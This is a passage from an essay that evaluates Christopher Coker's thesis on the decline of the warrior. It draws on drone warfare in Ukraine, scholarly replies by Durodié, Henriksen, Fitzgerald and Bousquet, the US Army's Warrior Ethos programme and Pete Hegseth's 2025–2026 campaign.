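On 28 February 2026, in the opening hours of the American and Israeli operation against Iran, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 156 people, most of them children. An American inquiry found that the targeting data still listed the school as part of a military compound, years after the two had separated. Officials blamed the old data, not the technology. Coker's forecast about technicians describes this kind of war better than his forecast about machines, because people were still making the decisions, but faster and with less understanding of what they were deciding.

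### Machines in a war for survival

Ukraine doesn't fit Coker's pairing of machines with instrumental war. Russia's invasion in 2022 put the state's survival in question, and *Psychological resilience in trench warfare* reports that half a million civilians with no combat experience moved into military roles in the early stages. Yet Ukraine now depends heavily on drones. In August 2026 Moscow's mayor counted some 600 heading for the capital in a single attack, according to OPB's *Ukraine launches one of its largest aerial attacks of the war* (2026). Weale had called drones "little more than a curiosity" in his review of *Warrior Geeks*, but Coker predicted their importance more accurately.

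Xue and colleagues note that the Russian and Ukrainian armies both use drones to make up for shortages of men and firepower. Ukraine's reasons for using them therefore have little to do with a loss of meaning. Autonomy also helps when jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Meduza reports that Ukraine has tested its own target-selecting AI in Russian-annexed Crimea. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*, citing the Wall Street Journal, described three Ukrainian drones that coordinated the timing of a strike on a Russian position among themselves. Russia's survival was not under threat when it invaded, yet it builds much the same weapons, so you can't tell from the weapons alone which side is fighting for its existence.

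The war has also shown that distance doesn't guarantee a drone pilot's safety. A Predator pilot in Nevada could expect to go home after work, but Kramer writes that drone pilots in Ukraine have become prime targets. The soldiers beneath the drones remain emotionally involved in the battle. Xue and colleagues describe constant watchfulness and helplessness among troops who can be attacked from the air at any moment, and cite a 21.5% rate of complex PTSD, a more severe form of PTSD, among Ukrainian personnel with combat experience. That figure reflects everything they went through, so it doesn't isolate the effect of drones.

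Coker could partly defend his forecast, because it was about Western societies that fight wars of choice, and Ukraine's war, unlike Kosovo, is not one. It is also unclear how much the war means to individual Ukrainian soldiers, since there are no published data on how ready recent conscripts have been to fight. But to defend the forecast this way, he would have to give up the link between machines and a loss of meaning.

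Full automation would be a harder case. If Ukraine could replace its pilots and then its infantry with machines, it would be tempted to do so, as would any government that wanted to spare its people. The country's survival would still be at stake, but hardly anyone would be left at the front to learn who they were by fighting.

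## How have reviewers, later scholars and Coker himself judged the argument?

Three well-known scholars of war reviewed the book soon after it came out: Andrew Bacevich in the *International History Review*, Beatrice Heuser in the *RUSI Journal* and Russell Weigley in the *Journal of Military History*. Coker's publisher, Lynne Rienner, advertises the book with a sentence from each review. Publishers choose such extracts to sell books, so they don't show whether the three accepted the argument. Weigley had a particular stake in the argument, since his *The American Way of War* (1973) popularized the phrase in the title of Coker's fourth chapter.

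More detailed judgements came later, mostly in response to books in which Coker restated or revised his case.

### Coker changes his mind about technology

Two years after forecasting a battlefield of technicians and machines, Coker published *The Future of War* (2004), whose subtitle refers to "the re-enchantment of war". Its synopsis criticises most commentators for imagining a future of drones and robots with no place for human will, as Coker himself had recently done. He now argued that biotechnology had revitalised war, that new technology would free the warrior from the mass slaughter of the twentieth century, and that soldiers would find their humanity again in battle.

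The subtitle alludes to the German sociologist Max Weber, who used "disenchantment" for the way technical and utilitarian thinking drives out meaning and wonder. Coker's new idea has an obvious appeal. An infantryman at Passchendaele in 1917 could be as brave as Achilles and still die from a shell fired miles away, or drown in the hole it made. A small team with good sensors and accurate weapons depends much more on each member's judgement. On this view, the age of mass armies and artillery was the worst time to be a warrior. The book is not entirely hopeful, though, and includes a chapter called "The Death of Sacrifice".

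By 2007 Coker was gloomy again. *The warrior ethos* opens with a chapter called "The Unhappy Warrior". According to the LSE's abstract, warriors' actions and even their thoughts are "increasingly patrolled", technology threatens their agency, and many who want to be warriors are becoming disenchanted with the profession. Coker complained that society expects a soldier to see war as an oncologist sees cancer, as something to study and fight but never to glory in.

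Coker reversed himself on technology twice in five years, and *Warrior Geeks* in 2013 stayed pessimistic. Throughout, he judged technology by whether fighters could still find meaning in what they did. His more lasting change was on whether warriors still exist. The 2002 title suggests wars fought without them, but in 2007 Coker held that one can always find warriors among soldiers, though unevenly spread, and that modern ones serve the state as well as their own needs. Even if these warriors are unhappy, they still exist, so this was a retreat from what the title suggests, and it made his argument more believable.

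Bill Durodié, a scholar of risk, reviewed the 2007 book in "Death of the warrior ethos" for the online magazine *spiked*. He admired Coker's account of how words like honour, duty and glory had lost their meaning, but thought Coker overstated the role of technology and seemed "mesmerised" by cybernetic warriors and unmanned aircraft. Durodié believed that Western elites had lost confidence in humanity and in their own ideas, then turned to technology and management to fill the gap.

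This puts Durodié close to Coker's 2002 argument, which began with the loss of meaning and ended with machines. If Durodié is right, a society that found a cause worth fighting for could have warriors again, whatever weapons it used.

Durodié also objected to Coker's picture of young Marines who style themselves on Hollywood heroes and rap lyrics and know nothing of Greek epic. He called it a lazy caricature and thought the real confusion was among the elites. He has a point, because a Marine who gets his idea of courage from a film is doing much what a Greek boy did with the *Iliad*, and Coker's history of the warrior ideal depends heavily on Greeks who learned courage that way.

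### Henriksen separates combat from war

The closest scholarly reply came from Henriksen, one of Coker's students, whose thesis reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the 2002 book. In his acknowledgements, Henriksen calls Coker an outstanding supervisor and describes Coker's books as "ruthlessly realistic yet deeply humanist".

Henriksen begins by accepting much of what Coker says about war. The philosopher Hegel thought governments had to shake their citizens with war from time to time to preserve their common spirit. Henriksen finds that war no longer unites the West in this way. The solidarity that followed the September 11 attacks was brief, and the invasion of Iraq caused divisions both between and within Western countries. As most European states gave up conscription, fewer voters had any experience of the armed forces. He thinks Western societies do agree that war is undesirable.

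He then argues that combat has not changed in the same way and still has the basic features and social structure it had in Homer's time. Other people are trying to kill you, you understand little of what is happening, and you depend on the few people beside you. Henriksen calls this an encounter with the "sublime", something so vast or terrible that it overwhelms the mind, and says it changes those who go through it. The bond within the group makes combat bearable for ordinary soldiers, and warriors find it intoxicating.

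One of his witnesses is Eric Haney, a founding member of Delta Force, who hated the waste of warfare but wrote, "I love the sensation of it." Another is Mike Goodale, a Ranger sergeant who went to Somalia in 1993. When his mother asked him why anybody would want to go to war, Goodale told her that you want to find out "if you can really do the job".

Goodale's answer is awkward for Coker because it has nothing to do with Somalia. To argue that instrumental war leads to the end of the warrior, Coker has to assume that fighters find meaning in a war's cause and in what the war means to their people. If they find it in combat instead, there could still be warriors even when governments go to war for purely practical reasons, as long as somebody has to go and fight.

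Henriksen also argues that instrumental war can increase the need for warriors. Western governments have wider security aims than ever and pursue them far from home, with limited budgets and manpower, against enemies who only have to avoid losing. Each person willing to fight therefore has to be very capable. Henriksen doesn't expect technology to solve this. In 1997 David Petraeus, later the American commander in Iraq, advised "never send a man when you can send a bullet". He later helped write the counterinsurgency manual, according to which firepower was not enough. In his 2008 thesis, Henriksen reckoned that major combat had lasted two months in Afghanistan and three weeks in Iraq, while the fighting afterwards had gone on for six years in Afghanistan and four in Iraq. He concluded that the West still needed warriors and had too few.

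But Henriksen also says that Western societies have come to respect warriors less because they distrust the deliberate use of force. Coker could accept everything Henriksen says about the need for warriors and still reply that a society which no longer honours them will struggle to find any.

The evidence about combat is also selective, since it comes largely from memoirs and interviews, often those of men whose lives centred on combat. Henriksen accepts that nobody can verify such stories objectively. He also quotes Franklin Miller, who served with Special Forces in Vietnam and met excellent soldiers there who couldn't bring themselves to shoot. Some would take any job in camp to avoid going out again. The memoirs show that some people find meaning in combat during an instrumental war, but not how common such people are.

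A harder problem is that combat isn't separate from the wider war. Henriksen writes that soldiers' motivation suffers badly when people at home challenge their cause. A man who comes home from an unpopular war has fought, but may not get the honour that a warrior also needs. The character of the war can therefore still affect him, though less directly than Coker's argument requires.

Henriksen's reply is also limited by its assumption that people will go on doing the fighting. It shows that an instrumental policy need not lead to the end of the warrior, but automation still could.

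### The US Army adopts the word

In *Warriors at the End of History*, the introduction to *Uncertain Warriors*, Fitzgerald (2023) shows that the idea behind the US Army's Warrior Ethos programme was older than Coker's book. Some mid-ranking officers thought the army had become too bureaucratic after Vietnam and called for a "warrior ethos". The victory over Iraq in 1991 silenced them for a while.

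The call returned during the 1990s. The army had lost its Soviet enemy and was keeping the peace in places like Haiti and Bosnia, and it missed its recruiting targets in 1998 and 1999. Conservatives complained that it was becoming politically correct. General Eric Shinseki, the chief of staff, tried to unify the army by giving all soldiers the black beret, which only the Rangers had worn until then. Critics accused him of handing out honour too freely. He launched the programme in the last weeks of his term in 2003, and his successor, General Peter Schoomaker, continued it. It made close combat a basic task for every soldier and taught cooks and clerks that they, too, were warriors.

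The complaint about the berets also applies to the word "warrior". Even soldiers who liked it disagreed about what it meant. General Kiszely, who had warned against losing the warrior ethos, asked in 2009 whether a warrior was just a military professional or a person with "a strong habitual liking for fighting". An army would recruit and train differently depending on which it wanted.

Fitzgerald also criticises Coker directly, citing *The Warrior Ethos* rather than the 2002 book. If the West had lost its appetite for war, he argues, it wouldn't have been content to send its small professional armies on endless combat missions that cost lives. He prefers the explanation in *The Combat Soldier* (2013) by the sociologist Anthony King. In King's account, mass armies of poorly trained citizens needed somebody to jump out of the trench and charge, in the hope that others would follow. A modern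 professional platoon has little need for such a hero because it wins by practising its drills, much as a sports team does, until everyone's movements fit together.

Fitzgerald's objection, like the death tolls in Iraq and Afghanistan, counts more against the idea that the West refuses to accept casualties than against the idea that war means little to it. A public that hardly notices deployments can put up with one after another, and a small volunteer force makes that easier. King's account partly supports Coker's prediction, since these infantrymen succeed through technique rather than individual heroism. But they fight at close range and in danger, so they are hardly divorced from the battlefield.

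Fitzgerald also describes a survey that the International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned in 1999, based on interviews with 12,860 people in twelve countries that had recently suffered war, among them Afghanistan and Somalia. One of the survey's authors later wrote that the people interviewed were aware that war "had lost its meaning as a social reality". Fighters said they could find no glory in it. This is the loss Coker described, but many of these people lived in the non-Western world, so the survey also counts against his view that existential war survived there.

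### Hegseth's campaign

Pete Hegseth, Donald Trump's defence secretary, has put the warrior at the centre of American military policy. In January 2025 he promised in *Secretary Hegseth's Message to the Force* (Hegseth, 2025) to achieve peace through strength "by restoring the warrior ethos, rebuilding our military, and reestablishing deterrence". That September he summoned hundreds of generals and admirals to the Marine base at Quantico, Virginia, and told them, "Today we end the war on warriors." A memo that followed the speech ordered all commanders to confirm in writing that they had completed the "Warrior Ethos Tasking" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025).

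Durodié had predicted something similar in 2008. He expected the army's earlier programme to fail as a lived ethos but do better in paper exercises, where, unlike on the battlefield, "targets are readily met".

Hegseth's language is partly consistent with Coker's argument, because calling for the warrior ethos to be restored implies that it has declined. In April 2026 Hegseth (2026) told the Senate that he and Trump still wanted to "reinvigorate" the ethos. Both men therefore see a decline, but they blame different things. Hegseth has tightened fitness and grooming standards, fired dozens of admirals and generals, barred transgender people from serving and ended diversity programmes. These are remedies for a force that its leaders have supposedly allowed to go soft. Coker attributed the decline to changes in war itself, and in his later books he increasingly blamed technology.

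Hegseth wants more of that technology. Asked whether the Pentagon should give service members AI or replace them with autonomous systems, he said it had to be both, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Pushes AI, Autonomy, Golden Dome in Defense Plan*. On 30 September 2026 he returned to Quantico to address junior officers and enlisted troops. According to The Straits Times' *‘No beardos, No weirdos, No wimps’* (2026), he told them that "wimps" had no place in the military and, in the same speech, announced a new "autonomous warfare command" for robotics. He also put three civilians, including Elon Musk, in charge of a study of future warfare.

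Hegseth's case for the warrior is also largely instrumental. The January message presents the ethos as a way to achieve peace and deter war. He opened his 2025 speech, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Addresses General and Flag Officers at Quantico*, with a Roman motto that those who long for peace must prepare for war. Achilles, by contrast, did not go to Troy to deter anyone. A government that values warriors for deterring enemies still treats war as a tool and the warrior as part of it.

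The campaign looks more like a response to a loss than a refutation of Coker, who, according to Fitzgerald, saw the revived ethos as a futile attempt to renew Western appreciation of the warrior. But if Coker's argument is supported both when armies stop talking about warriors and when they start again, then their vocabulary can't test it. Testing it would take evidence about why people enlist, what they want from combat and whether civilians honour them for it.

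The speeches offer little such evidence. The troops gave Hegseth a standing ovation in 2026, whereas the generals had sat in silence a year earlier. However, the political scientist Peter Feaver attributed the generals' silence to their duty to stay nonpartisan, and applause for a boss is also weak evidence.

The war with Iran is more informative. Seven months after it began, it had killed thousands of Iranians and 18 American service members, and it was deeply unpopular in the United States. Leaders' talk of warriors had not given the war much meaning for the public. Still, the complaint in the title of Coker's opening chapter, "The Warrior's Dishonor", is hard to make about a government that holds up the warrior as its ideal.

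### A volume by friends and students

A year after Coker's death, Quillette's *The Last of the Human Warriors* revisited his question in the context of a larger war. It argued that such a war would need warriors and doubted whether Western states could provide them after nearly eight decades of "peaceful consumption".

In September 2026 Williams and Ankersen published *Coker on War*, a collection of ten chapters on his work. Both editors wrote their doctorates under Coker, and the publisher, Hurst, which also published *Warrior Geeks*, calls the book a homage. Its contributors are therefore sympathetic judges, though some of the praise on its cover implies criticism. The military historian Hew Strachan describes Coker as "sometimes infuriating but always illuminating". King, whose account of the infantry Fitzgerald prefers to Coker's, calls Coker's work "literary, imaginative and allusive",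 qualities that make it a pleasure to read but also hard to test.

Henriksen contributes the chapter on strategic thinking, and Antoine Bousquet the one on the warrior. In his 2013 review of *Warrior Geeks* for Global Policy, Bousquet accepted that some readers would find the warrior too martial and aristocratic a figure to mourn. He thought they should still worry about handing decisions to machines, because a moral choice needs someone who commits to it and takes responsibility. He read the book more as an extrapolation of trends that people can still change than as a prophecy.

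Bousquet's version of the argument is easier to accept than Coker's because it doesn't require admiring warriors or thinking that war reveals who we are. But it defends human agency in general rather than the warrior in particular, since a conscript who hates war can take responsibility for a killing as well as a warrior like Achilles can.
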